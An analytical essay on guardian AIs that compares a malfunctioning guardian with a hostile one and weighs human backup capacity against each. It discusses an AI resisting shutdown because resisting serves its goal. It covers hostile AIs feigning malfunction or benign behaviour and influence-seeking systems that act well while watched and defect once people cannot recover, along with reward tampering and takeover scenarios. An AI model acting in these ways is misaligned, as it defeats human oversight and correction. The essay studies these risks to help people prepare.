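# A malfunctioning guardian AI compared with a hostile one, and what human backups are worth against each

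## What a guardian AI is, and how a malfunction differs from an adversary

A guardian AI is a highly capable AI that people entrust with protecting humanity from catastrophes, including those that other AIs might cause. Nobody has built one. The idea appeals mainly to people who expect new technology to give small groups more and more destructive power, and who doubt that governments can watch closely enough or act fast enough to stop them all. A guardian powerful enough to stop them could also do enormous harm. The obvious worry is that it might turn on the people it protects, but it might also malfunction, as other machines do. Anyone preparing for a guardian's failure needs to know how similar these two events are, because a store of food or a trained repair crew could be very useful after a malfunction but useless in a war against the guardian.

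### Proposals for a guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described an "AI nanny", a machine that would keep the planet under control while people work out how to reach a good Singularity, the moment when machines far cleverer than people begin to remake the world faster than people can follow. He assumes that nobody can halt technical progress, that progress lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, that human monitoring will fall further behind, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable anyway. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that stays friendly while it redesigns itself.

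Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI that would exceed human intelligence about as far as humans exceed apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world, a huge number of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars, and the automation in homes and buildings. Its programmed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. The article also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

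The physicist Max Tegmark includes two more guardians among the twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises both. The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose task is to prevent anyone from creating another, and it interferes in human affairs as little as that task allows. The "protector god" is nearly omniscient and omnipotent. It makes people as happy as possible, but only through interventions that leave them feeling in charge of their lives, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

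How quickly people noticed a failure would depend on the kind of guardian. If an AI Nanny stopped, transport, factories and heating could stop too, and everyone would know within the hour. People living under a gatekeeper might run most of their own affairs, so its breakdown could go unnoticed until somebody built the second superintelligence it was meant to prevent. A protector god's failure would be even harder to notice. People who did not believe in it would see only a run of bad luck, and few of them would have kept a backup.

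According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees about the difficulty. Other stated concerns are that nobody can specify a machine's goals precisely, and that an AI Nanny with the wrong goals would refuse correction. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and suggests also programming the AI to stay open to the possibility that it has misread its other goals, but admits that the AI might misread that instruction too.

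### What people would keep in reserve

Human backup capacity is the knowledge, supplies, tools and organisation that let people survive, repair or replace the guardian without its help. Goertzel's list of what the AI Nanny would run suggests what this would require. To survive its loss, people would need food, water, medicine and electricity that do not depend on its factories and vehicles, stores to cover the first months, machinery with manual controls, and enough practice to operate it. To repair the guardian, they would need engineers who understand its design, physical access to its hardware, and a clean copy of its software and goals on media that it cannot alter. To replace it, they would need their own disease surveillance, their own defences against other AIs, and perhaps a simpler guardian in storage. Someone would also need the authority to declare that the guardian has failed,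 and a way to spread the news outside its network.

Replacement is the awkward part of the backup because it conflicts with the guardian's goals. The AI Nanny has a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a second guardian in storage looks very much like one. The conflict is clearer for the gatekeeper, whose whole purpose is to prevent a second superintelligence. Designers who want people to be able to replace the guardian would have to write an exception into its goals from the start.

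The case against preparing human backups is the capability-gap argument, which rests on the difference in ability between a superintelligence and the people who would have to resist or replace it. A hostile guardian would plan better than people, design better weapons, and predict their moves better than they could predict its own, so it could find and defeat whatever shelter or resistance they prepared. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* argue that countering, containing or keeping up with a superintelligence is risky. The publisher's description at Schweitzer Online states more bluntly that "the contest wouldn't even be close." Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* assumes less, arguing that even AIs of human-level ability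 could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. A review in Lawfare, however, lists whether an AI takeover would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a backup is useless against a hostile guardian.

Even if we accept the capability-gap argument, it settles the value of human backups only against a coherent adversary, meaning a guardian that consistently pursues ends opposed to human survival or control and adapts its plans to human countermeasures. It leaves open their value in a partial failure, in which the guardian protects people badly or not at all but carries out no coherent strategy against them. A guardian that has halted, or split into parts that work against each other, has no strategy for people to outwit. It may once have been far more able than people, but it is no longer directing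 that ability against them. People instead face the loss of its protection and whatever damage a very large machine does while it fails, and food stores and repair crews are useful for dealing with both.

### Two devils and two computers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew a similar line in theological terms. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he asked which of two devils resembles the disorder that scientists struggle against. The Manichaean devil is a real opponent that will use any trick to win. It keeps its policy secret and changes it when people begin to discover it. The Augustinian devil has no power of its own and is a measure of human weakness. People may need all their resources to uncover what it is doing, but once they do, it does not change its behaviour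 just to confuse them again. Wiener held that nature is a devil of the Augustinian kind.

Wiener concluded from this that mistakes matter more against an opponent than against nature. A research physicist can take as long as the experiment needs, because nature does not change in response to the method, so the physicist's best moments decide the result. A chess player's worst moments decide the game, because an alert opponent will exploit them. The same difference applies to a crew trying to repair a guardian. If the guardian is merely broken, the crew can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, provided that people survive the failures. If it is hostile, one careless step, such as discussing the plan over a network that it monitors, can undo nine good ones.

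Computer security also distinguishes malfunctions from adversaries. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that a program on "Murphy's computer" has to work despite random errors and mistakes. "Satan's computer" is far worse, because an intelligent enemy controls it and makes it give subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moments. The phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages with which computers establish who they are talking to. Even careful people often get these protocols wrong, though an exchange may have only two to five messages. A disastrous flaw in one protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a weakness in another, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. Random noise would almost never hit on flaws like these, but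 an enemy looks for them.

One of Anderson and Needham's cases resembles the problem of switching off a guardian AI. When a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster would send a message over the air telling the customer's decoder to disable its smartcard. Attackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this particular message. A decoder with a loose connection might also have missed the message, but it would have missed others too, and the broadcaster could have tried again. A damaged guardian may likewise miss a shutdown order by accident, and sending it again might work, but resending won't help if a hostile guardian has arranged to block the order.

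Anderson and Needham hope that lessons from programming Satan's computer, where an adversary causes the failures, will help people who program Murphy's, where failures are accidental. This is sensible advice for engineers, because preparing for an adversary also protects against accidents with little or no extra work. It is harder to apply to guardian AIs because of the capability gap between them and humans. If no human preparation can withstand a hostile superintelligence, the only preparations still worth making are those suited to a malfunction, and their value depends on how often malfunction is the cause of a guardian's failure.

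### Predicting a machine that no longer works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the difference through prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three "stances" from which a person might predict a chess-playing computer's moves. From the design stance, the person works through the program and assumes each part does its job. From the physical stance, the person ignores what the parts are for and applies the laws of nature to the actual state of the hardware. From the intentional stance, the person ignores both program and wiring, attributes certain goals and information to the machine, and asks what the most rational move would be. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict from the design or physical stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational opponent.

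The intentional stance assumes that the machine was designed well and works as designed, so a short circuit can falsify its predictions at any time. Dennett argues that a malfunction can be predicted only from the physical stance, unless somebody designed the machine to malfunction. He therefore assigns the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner, and the physical stance to its repairman.

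Knowing a hostile guardian's goals helps people work out which targets matter to it and which it can ignore. When a guardian is broken, knowing its goals reveals very little about what it will do next, and people would do better to inspect the machinery. That is a reason to prioritize diagnostic tools and hardware access when planning backups.

A malfunction can still be hard to deal with. Dennett notes that people usually reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with a simple cause that is easy to find, such as an unplugged computer or one with flood water in it. Even in 1971, tracing a chess computer's moves through its circuits would have been hopeless. A guardian that has stopped completely is like the unplugged computer, but one that still runs with a small fault deep in its software may be unpredictable from every stance, because it is too irrational for the intentional stance, too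 damaged for the design stance and too complicated for the physical stance.

Observers are also likely to mistake a malfunction for hostility, or hostility for a malfunction. Dennett says that when somebody's behaviour surprises us, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different aims, and only later doubt the person's rationality. People watching a guardian behave strangely would probably look for its plan before they looked for a fault. Wiener, by contrast, worried that scientists get used to an honourable enemy, which makes them easy to dupe in politics and war. An engineer with that training might keep debugging a guardian that was actually hostile.

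### A working test

A test that depends on neither habit would help. Wiener's devils suggest taking some step against the failure and seeing whether the failure changes in response. Suppose a guardian's drones stop delivering insulin to a region, and people send lorries instead. Most of the lorries will get through if the guardian is broken, but a hostile guardian will close the bridges, and when people then try boats, it will jam the harbour locks.

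A guardian AI can change its behavior in response to people without being hostile. A thermostat with a faulty sensor burns more fuel when somebody opens a window, but it has no strategy. Wiener describes feedback, the adjustment of future conduct by past performance, as something that quite simple machines have. Somebody can still defeat the thermostat by cutting off its fuel. The telling sign of an adversary is that it keeps defeating human efforts even when people try something entirely different.

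A more serious weakness is that a hostile guardian can pretend to be broken. Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) mentions the possibility that an AI might pretend to be benign for years, and pass every relevant test, while it waits to take over. It could as easily fake a malfunction. A visible response to a countermeasure is therefore stronger evidence of hostility than the lack of a response is evidence against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a hostile guardian would respond visibly half the time and lie low the other half, and that a broken guardian would appear to respond, by coincidence, one time in twenty. A visible response then multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.5/0.05, which is 10, and the absence of a response multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Starting from even odds, the probability of hostility would rise to 91% after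 one visible response, but would still be 34% after one quiet trial. Four quiet trials in a row would bring it down to about 7% if the trials were independent, but they would not be, because a guardian that lies low in the first trial has every reason to lie low in the other three.

The test also needs people who are still alive to run it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a failure that involves human extinction a "malignant failure", and *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, lists two features of such failures. People get no second try, and the failure presupposes enough success to have produced an agent of unprecedented competence. The first feature limits the test to failures that leave time for a trial. The second is more encouraging for anyone keeping a backup, because a guardian must work extremely well to be an adversary at all.

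### Goals and competence

The test sorts failures by how they behave. Other writers sort them by cause, and the two schemes do not match. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They name malfunction as the trigger and divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction". In misalignment, a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended. In pure malfunction, the system stops working as intended without being misaligned. Their example of pure malfunction comes from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute", because the string was so rare that the model had never used it.

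In this vocabulary, a guardian that schemes against humanity counts as malfunctioning. Stix and colleagues chose this usage to reconcile the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which traces loss of control to misalignment, with the International AI Safety Report, which lists it among risks from malfunction. But the broad sense is unhelpful for deciding about backups, because it covers both an adversary and a breakdown. It is better to reserve "malfunction" for failures that involve no strategy.

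Even the term "pure malfunction" does not quite separate the right cases. An inept guardian with the wrong goals is misaligned, but it may only blunder. A hardware error that rewrites a goal begins as a pure malfunction, of the kind that Stix and colleagues expect almost any system to suffer eventually, but ends as misalignment. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the guardian still has the goals its makers gave it and whether it can still pursue a goal competently.

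| | Competence intact | Competence degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Goals intact | A working guardian: it detects an engineered plague early and contains it. | A partial failure: it still aims to contain plagues, but its sensors fail and it misses one. |
| Goals corrupted | A coherent adversary: an error reverses its health goal, and it spreads disease with skill and resists correction. | A partial failure: an error reverses its health goal, but its parts work against each other and no plan gets finished. |

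The bottom row draws on examples from Yampolskiy. A reversed sign in the function that scores a system's results could turn a machine for curing cancer into one that maximises the number of cases. A hacker could reverse the sign. A cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect could also do so if the system's friendliness happened to be stored in a single bit of memory, although Yampolskiy considers that very unlikely. Yampolskiy also mentions that an AI's internal modules could conflict over different sub-goals.

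Where a fault occurs seems to determine which column of the table it leads to. *Superintelligence 12* compares two mistakes with a satellite navigation device. If a driver types in the wrong address, the device gives competent directions to the wrong place. If someone miswires the device, it probably won't work at all. As a rule of thumb, mistakes in what people ask for tend to leave competence intact, while damage to the parts tends to destroy it. The reversed sign is the worrying exception, because a very small piece of damage has the same effect as a wrong address. The table doesn't show how often damage changes an AI's goals but leaves it competent, which would have to be found by experiment.

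The table also leaves out differences of degree. "Degraded" has to be judged against human ability. If a guardian stands as far above humans as humans stand above apes, it could lose much of its ability and still plan better than anyone trying to stop it. If its goals were also corrupted, it would be an adversary even in its weakened state.

### An adversary without malice

The bottom left cell does not require hatred, ambition or any wish to rule. Write *U* for the corrupted goal, and suppose that people try to switch the guardian off. Once it is off, it can do nothing more for *U*. So, as long as resistance is cheap and likely to succeed,

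E[*U* | resist] > E[*U* | comply],

where E stands for the expected amount of *U* that results. A competent planner takes the option with the higher expected value, which means that it resists. It will resist the next attempt for the same reason, and it will adapt its methods to whatever people try, because adapting is part of competence. A large capability gap makes resistance cheap. From the outside this is Wiener's Manichaean devil in every respect that matters to the people affected.

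Understanding what people meant would not help either. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, people tell an AI to make them smile, and it does so by acting on their facial muscles. The AI may know that they meant something else, but its goal is smiles. A guardian could go wrong in this way with a goal that still sounds like its original one. Yampolskiy warns that AIs tasked with protecting humanity may become like over-strict parents, preventing people from exercising any free will. Such a guardian would keep everyone alive, but it would still be an adversary because it would be working competently against human control.

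A reversed sign could make a guardian AI hostile even if it is never tempted by power. Steven Pinker and Goertzel both argue against such temptation, and they are probably right. Pinker, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* quotes, points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of primate evolution. Goertzel says that the idea that power corrupts is a truth about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals, like his AI Nanny, has no tendency to drop them for selfish ones. But in one respect his design makes a reversed sign more dangerous. The AI Nanny has a strong inhibition against modifying its goals, and after a fault has changed them, that inhibition protects the changed version. It is also instructed to remain more powerful than any human for 200 years, so a corrupted AI Nanny would not have to acquire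 power first.

Some corrupted goals would be harmless. A guardian whose new goal is to do nothing, for example, counts as a partial failure. Bostrom's work suggests that fewer goals are harmless than one might think. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips can, after making them, always use more resources to become more certain that there are ten. This assumes an agent that maximises without limit, and commenters on *Superintelligence 12* object that people do not decide that way and that a sensible designer would not build a machine that does.

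### Faulty in one place and strategic in another

A failure may fit more than one cell of the table, because a system can be competent at some things and not at others. Dennett's chess computer was rational only about chess. The model that misread "SolidGoldMagikarp" handled ordinary words well. Wiener saw the same unevenness in himself, admitting that he worked effectively in science but kept ruining his chess games through carelessness.

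A guardian might therefore have a fault in its disease sensors and none in its ability to defend itself. Suppose it reports no outbreak while people are dying of one. Its goals are intact, and its readings show nothing wrong. A repair crew arrives to replace the sensors and adjust the software that interprets them. Because the guardian has a strong inhibition against interference with its goals, it classes the visit as tampering and locks every entrance the crew tries. It behaves as an adversary towards the crew. But doctors in the next town, who diagnose patients with their own microscopes and isolate the sick, meet no resistance, because their work doesn't affect anything the guardian is defending. The working test gives opposite answers for the two groups, and both are correct. The doctors face a partial failure, so their microscopes are useful, but the crew's spare sensors are useless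 until someone can get inside to install them.

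## Scenarios in which a guardian fails without a plan against people

A microscope or a spare sensor helps only people who live long enough to use it. How long they have depends on what a failing guardian stops doing, what its machines go on doing without it, and which dangers it was holding back. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), the main source on these questions, sorts several dozen catastrophes by how powerful the AI is when they happen. The last group concerns a "singleton", a single AI that already rules the world. Nobody is left who could overpower it, but it can still break. Each added part multiplies the number of states it can be in, so testing becomes difficult and eventually hopeless. Turchin and Denkenberger think a halt at this late stage is improbable, though they give no figure, and that researchers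 have mostly ignored it.

Such a guardian could halt, degrade while looking normal, split into conflicting parts, or carry on with corrupted goals.

### The guardian halts

Some causes of a halt are ordinary. A self-improving AI has to test each new version of its code, stop the old version and start the new one. Turchin and Denkenberger note that any changeover can go wrong, and that the AI may lose control of its surroundings while it reboots. It could also enter an infinite loop, which looks like a halt from outside, or finish its task and stop.

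Turchin and Denkenberger also list stranger and less convincing causes, known as "philosophical landmines". An AI might notice that no fact about the world proves any goal to be the right one, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. But a chess program plays to win without any justification for that goal, because its code doesn't require one. The danger is greater, as they say, for an AI whose designers let it revise its own goals. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine whether every possible program will halt. Turchin and Denkenberger overstate this result when they cite it to show that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Engineers may still be able to prove whether a particular program will halt if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

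When the guardian halts, everything it controls directly stops. Turchin and Denkenberger's examples include critical infrastructure, brain implants, clouds of microscopic robots, and protection against other AIs. Equipment with its own controls keeps running, including hospital generators but also armed drones. They claim that the more advanced the AI is, the more dangerous its halt will be.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe one way this could happen. They imagine an economy so fully automated that robot factories and specialised computers have replaced every machine people knew how to run. If the AI stops, people inherit equipment they can neither operate nor maintain. They have to rebuild by their own labour, possibly from a primitive level and during violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that this "may or may not be an existential threat", depending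 on the state of the world when the AI stops. An AI that stopped on its first day would do no harm, because people would still have their old machines and skills.

So the danger comes from dependence on the guardian, which does not necessarily grow with its intelligence. A gatekeeper that only prevents a second superintelligence could be as intelligent as Goertzel's AI Nanny and still leave people running the farms and power stations, so its halt would not cut off anyone's electricity. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim is persuasive for a guardian that runs the economy, but for one that only guards against a threat, the claim's strength depends on what that threat is.

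Some recovery windows (the time between the guardian's failure and the point after which people can no longer recover) would be very short. People who need insulin or winter heating may have days or weeks. The window for food is longer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models yields of corn, rice, soybean and wheat after a worldwide failure of the electrical grid. In the first year, while farmers ration the remaining fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks run out, the loss is 35% to 48%, and it could reach 75% in the worst-hit regions. Most African countries lose less. The model omits improved crop varieties for lack of data, so it probably understates the losses, but people could eat much of the corn and soybean that now feeds animals.

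Losses on that scale could starve a great many people, but they are a long way from extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this distinction, arguing that people live so far apart and in such different conditions that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. However, Moersdorf and colleagues modelled present-day farms, whose owners know how to farm. If the guardian's robots did all the planting and nobody had kept a tractor that a person could drive, people might survive only until the stored food ran out.

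Manual operation is therefore the most valuable capacity after a halt, but it can easily exist only on paper. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which advises firms that depend on AI, calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has atrophied. A real fallback needs staff who can still do the work without the AI and practise it often. Switching off the machine does not restore lost skills. *AI Debris* (2026) describes organisations that remove a failed system and then find themselves short of skilled people, unwritten know-how, and confidence in their own judgement.

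A simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests how much practice might be enough. In it, people lose skill as they hand tasks to a capable AI and regain it when the AI is unavailable. With the AI always on, human capability settles at 0.127 on a scale where 0.3 marks collapse. With the AI off for a quarter of the time, it settles at 0.346. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and it would be reckless for a government to switch off its plague defences one week in four. But a guardian has many functions, and drills could rotate among them. For example, one region could run its own trains and water for a week while the guardian continued to watch for disease everywhere.

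### The return of suppressed threats

When a guardian halts, its protection also ends. Climate researchers have studied a similar problem in solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would mask the effect of greenhouse gases without removing them, so if the spraying stopped, the masked warming would arrive fast, which is called termination shock. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, point out that this happens only if the cooling is large, stops suddenly and stays off. After a month without spraying, 92% of the particles would still be in place. Operators who resumed within a few months would see no appreciable rise in temperature, so Parker and Irvine recommend keeping backup equipment. Estrada (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and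 geophysical tipping dynamics*, replies that optimists overlook the damage that such rapid warming could do. Backup equipment matters more if Estrada is right, because failing to resume in time would do more harm.

A guardian's buffer, the time between its failure and the return of a threat, would depend on how it had suppressed that threat. If it had prevented rival AIs by controlling the factories that make advanced chips, anyone who wanted to build a rival would first have to build a factory, which would take years. But if it had allowed rivals to exist and kept them locked in their data centres, the buffer might last only hours. Similarly, the buffer against a dangerous virus would be longer if the guardian had destroyed the samples than if it had only guarded the freezer. Designers who want a longer buffer should prefer a guardian that removes dangers to one that contains them.

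The comparison with climate understates the danger in one respect. People who want a forbidden weapon might prepare for years and act on the day the guardian stops, whereas the warming that follows a gap in the spraying involves no such planning.

A rival AI is the most serious objection to the hopeful view of a halt, because people would then face a coherent adversary other than the guardian. A new rival would at least be weaker than the guardian had been. Turchin and Denkenberger call an AI only slightly above human level a "young AI" and expect it to have to fight for its survival. They also expect a young AI that is short of time to choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or making a simple biological weapon. Human backups might survive some of these attacks, but it would be much better to have a guardian running again before the rival was ready.

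To restart the guardian, people need some idea of why it stopped, because their stored copy may have the same fault. Turchin and Denkenberger warn of "sleeping" bugs, which the first programmers leave in the design and which appear only much later. Every copy would contain the same bug, so the original and its backups could all halt for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Dung and Mai raise the same issue about AI safety techniques, where the value of having several layers depends on how correlated their failures are. A simpler guardian built by a different team would be a better backup than ten exact copies.

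Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI would design its own way to recover from most bugs, such as a "safe mode". In case it doesn't, people could build a modest safe mode themselves. Old, simple, well-tested programs would keep water, power and disease monitoring running while the main system was down. This would give people a real chance of surviving a halt, if the safe mode shared as little as possible with the failed system.

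### The guardian degrades slowly

Slow degradation is less frightening than a halt but may leave people in a worse position, because nobody knows when the recovery window opened. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes something like it in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but over time the measure diverges from the real aim. An automated police force, for instance, would start by reducing crime and complaints, but would eventually meet its targets by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would correct the measures until the system became too complex for them to do so. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

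A guardian trained to minimise recorded outbreaks could fail in the same way, by recording fewer outbreaks rather than preventing them. It would still supply food and electricity, and its reports would show few outbreaks, but it would have stopped protecting people from them. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a self-improving AI may introduce bugs each time it rewrites its code, and that even subtle tampering with its own reward could greatly reduce its usefulness.

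A guardian can also become dangerous without any part of it wearing out, if the world changes and its goals do not. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that makes people richer but does not recognise that growth itself creates new dangers. They take a formula for the hazard rate *m*, the chance of extinction per unit of time given survival so far:

*m* = *k* · *C*^ε · *H*^(−β)

Here *C* is consumption, *H* is the amount of "safety goods" society has accumulated, and *k*, ε and β are positive constants. When people in charge see the danger rising, they invest in *H* and bring the hazard down. An AI whose values were fixed before anyone noticed the danger may not respond, in which case *m* = *k* · *C*^ε. In an invented case where the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and ε is 1, the hazard also grows by 10% a year. The total chance of extinction is about 6% over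 the first 20 years, 37% over 40 years and 71% over 50. Someone who reviewed the guardian's record after 20 years would probably find it satisfactory.

Stores of food don't help with this, because nobody would know when to open them. People need to be able to take their own measurements, though their instruments don't have to match the guardian's. A town that keeps its own register of deaths and sends its own people to sample the sewage can discover that the official figures are false without knowing how the guardian produces them. Outcomes that ordinary people can count are a better check than any score the guardian reports about itself.

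Even with good evidence that the guardian is failing, people may hesitate to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI built into power grids, communications and finance could disrupt civilisation. A guardian that still does nine jobs well and one badly would have many defenders, some with good arguments. If the recovery window is ten years and people spend eight of them noticing the problem and arguing about it, they have two years to rebuild whatever skills they have lost. Christiano also expects that many automated systems, each pursuing its simple goal, would eventually resist any large attempt to reform them. People therefore have a real chance of recovering only if they keep measuring the guardian's performance and act early.

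### The guardian splits, or its agents carry on alone

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest several ways a guardian could break down. A small self-copying program could spread inside it like a virus. They say that a self-copying rule killed Eurisko, an early program that could improve itself. Parts of the AI that handle different sub-goals could compete for resources, as government departments do. Robots on distant space missions could rebel because the centre is too far away to control them. A guardian could also build an improved version of itself for testing, and that version could resist being deleted.

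Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that complete unity is impossible, because every known mind and government has internal divisions and holds together only while it acts against outside resistance. This gives some reason to think a guardian could divide against itself, but no designer could copy one set of goals into every part of a human mind or government. If two copies of a guardian want the same thing for the world, the copy facing deletion has no obvious reason to fight unless it believes the other will do the job badly. That exception could matter, because designers make a new version when they want it to differ from the old one. If the article is right, a repair crew should avoid anything that looks like an attack, because a common enemy might reunite the parts.

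A split guardian loses its coordination but keeps its machines, factories and weapons. Even well-meaning parts could fight each other. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about all living things. People might do well under either, but a war between them could wreck the surface of the Earth. An AI that values human lives can also be blackmailed by one that does not, for example with a threat to release a deadly virus. One proposed solution is for the AIs to show each other their source code and merge their goals, but Turchin and Denkenberger object that an AI could fake its code.

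In such a war, human backups would mainly help people stay out of the way. Scattered settlements, shelters and several months of food would help them outlast a short conflict, although not one that ruined the climate or the soil. The ability to restart a guardian would be less useful, since a third armed party might make things worse. It would be better to plan in advance how to settle the dispute peacefully. For example, designers could build every copy to obey whichever one holds a key that people keep offline. That works only while the copies still follow the rule, so it suits a split caused by a copying accident much better than one in which part of the guardian has rewritten its own goals.

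Machines might instead keep running after the centre has halted. Turchin and Denkenberger consider this worse than the halt itself, because robots without supervision could develop dangerous behaviour, and military drones could start wars. But most machines need fuel, ammunition and spare parts. If the factories have stopped, people may only have to hide until the drones run down, provided their own supplies last longer than the drones' do. Hiding is less useful against machines that can copy themselves, because their numbers can grow over time. Designers could make every machine shut down when it loses contact with the centre, but that would stop ambulances as well as armed drones, so the rule should depend on what the machine can do.

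### When a breakdown gives other systems an opening

In the second half of his essay, Christiano explains how a breakdown without a plan can produce an adversary. Training selects AI systems that perform well. Some of them may seek influence for its own sake, and these will perform well too, because good behaviour gains them influence while people are watching. Testing does not easily remove them, because if people give more power to systems that seem straightforward, a system that seeks power does best by seeming straightforward.

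At this stage, people notice when a system misbehaves, switch it off and repair the damage. But as society hands more work to machines, it eventually reaches what Christiano calls "the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. From then on, systems that seek influence have a reason to stop cooperating, even if their goals have not changed, because nobody will be able to remove them afterwards.

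This can be put as a simple inequality. Let *S* be the influence that a system keeps by behaving well, *D* the influence it would have after a breakdown from which people did not recover, and *r* the probability that people would recover and remove it. Turning against people pays when

(1 − *r*) · *D* > *S*.

If *D* is five times *S*, it is worthwhile whenever *r* is below 80%. Growing dependence lowers *r* each year, so these systems could suddenly behave differently without any internal change.

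Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few automated systems to fail, which creates conditions the others were not trained for, and more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how such failures could spread so far. When many industries rely on the same few models and platforms, a single fault can reach otherwise unrelated sectors. Afterwards, people face both the damage and a number of capable systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

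A guardian's halt would be a very large shock of this kind. Even if the guardian had no plan against people, some of the systems it had supervised might seek influence, and its failure would leave them unsupervised. People who had prepared only for machines that stopped working would not be ready for these systems.

Yet the inequality also implies that backups could prevent a betrayal as well as soften its effects, a use missing from the capability-gap argument. Anything that raises *r* makes turning against people less attractive, and working farms, trained operators and a replacement guardian could all do so. This would deter only systems that know the backups work and that could not defeat people anyway, which rules out a mature superintelligence. Christiano thinks that reducing dependence on fragile machines would take a large, deliberate and possibly very expensive effort. People would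 have to make it while everything was still working, when it would look like a waste of money.

### The guardian's goals are corrupted

Turchin and Denkenberger consider a single flipped bit in the guardian's goal, as Yampolskiy does, and they think the consequences could cascade. An error the guardian makes while rewriting its own code could have the same effect. The outcome then depends mostly on how much of the guardian's competence survives, as the earlier table of goals and competence showed.

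Reward tampering shows how the same bug could lead to very different results. An AI that learns to set its own reward directly may stop acting. For people this is the same as a halt, and manual operation, stored supplies and a restart would all help. But Turchin and Denkenberger note that the AI might instead build ever larger blocks of memory to hold an ever larger reward. It would then compete with people for materials and energy, and would have a strong incentive to stop them from interfering.

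Some writers fear an outcome worse than extinction. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a "near miss", in which designers get an AI's values almost right and the small error does more harm than a large one would. In an extreme version, a cosmic ray reverses the sign of a perfect description of human values, and the AI sets out to create what people most dread. In a milder one, the AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds, which an AI that cared only about paperclips would have no interest in doing, but it builds them slightly wrong, so that they suffer from mental illness.

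Tomasik also gives an everyday example. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, an aide asked a member of Hillary Clinton's technical staff whether a warning email was genuine. The staff member replied that it was "legitimate" but had meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

The argument casts doubt on an assumption behind backups, that survival is always better than extinction. If a near miss were likely, helping people to survive might only prolong their suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider risks of extreme suffering to be comparable in severity and probability to the risk of extinction. Tomasik, though, has no firm opinion on whether a near miss would be worse overall than an indifferent AI. An AI with nearly human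 values might at least avoid causing the worst agonies, while an indifferent one might simulate suffering creatures whenever that was useful.

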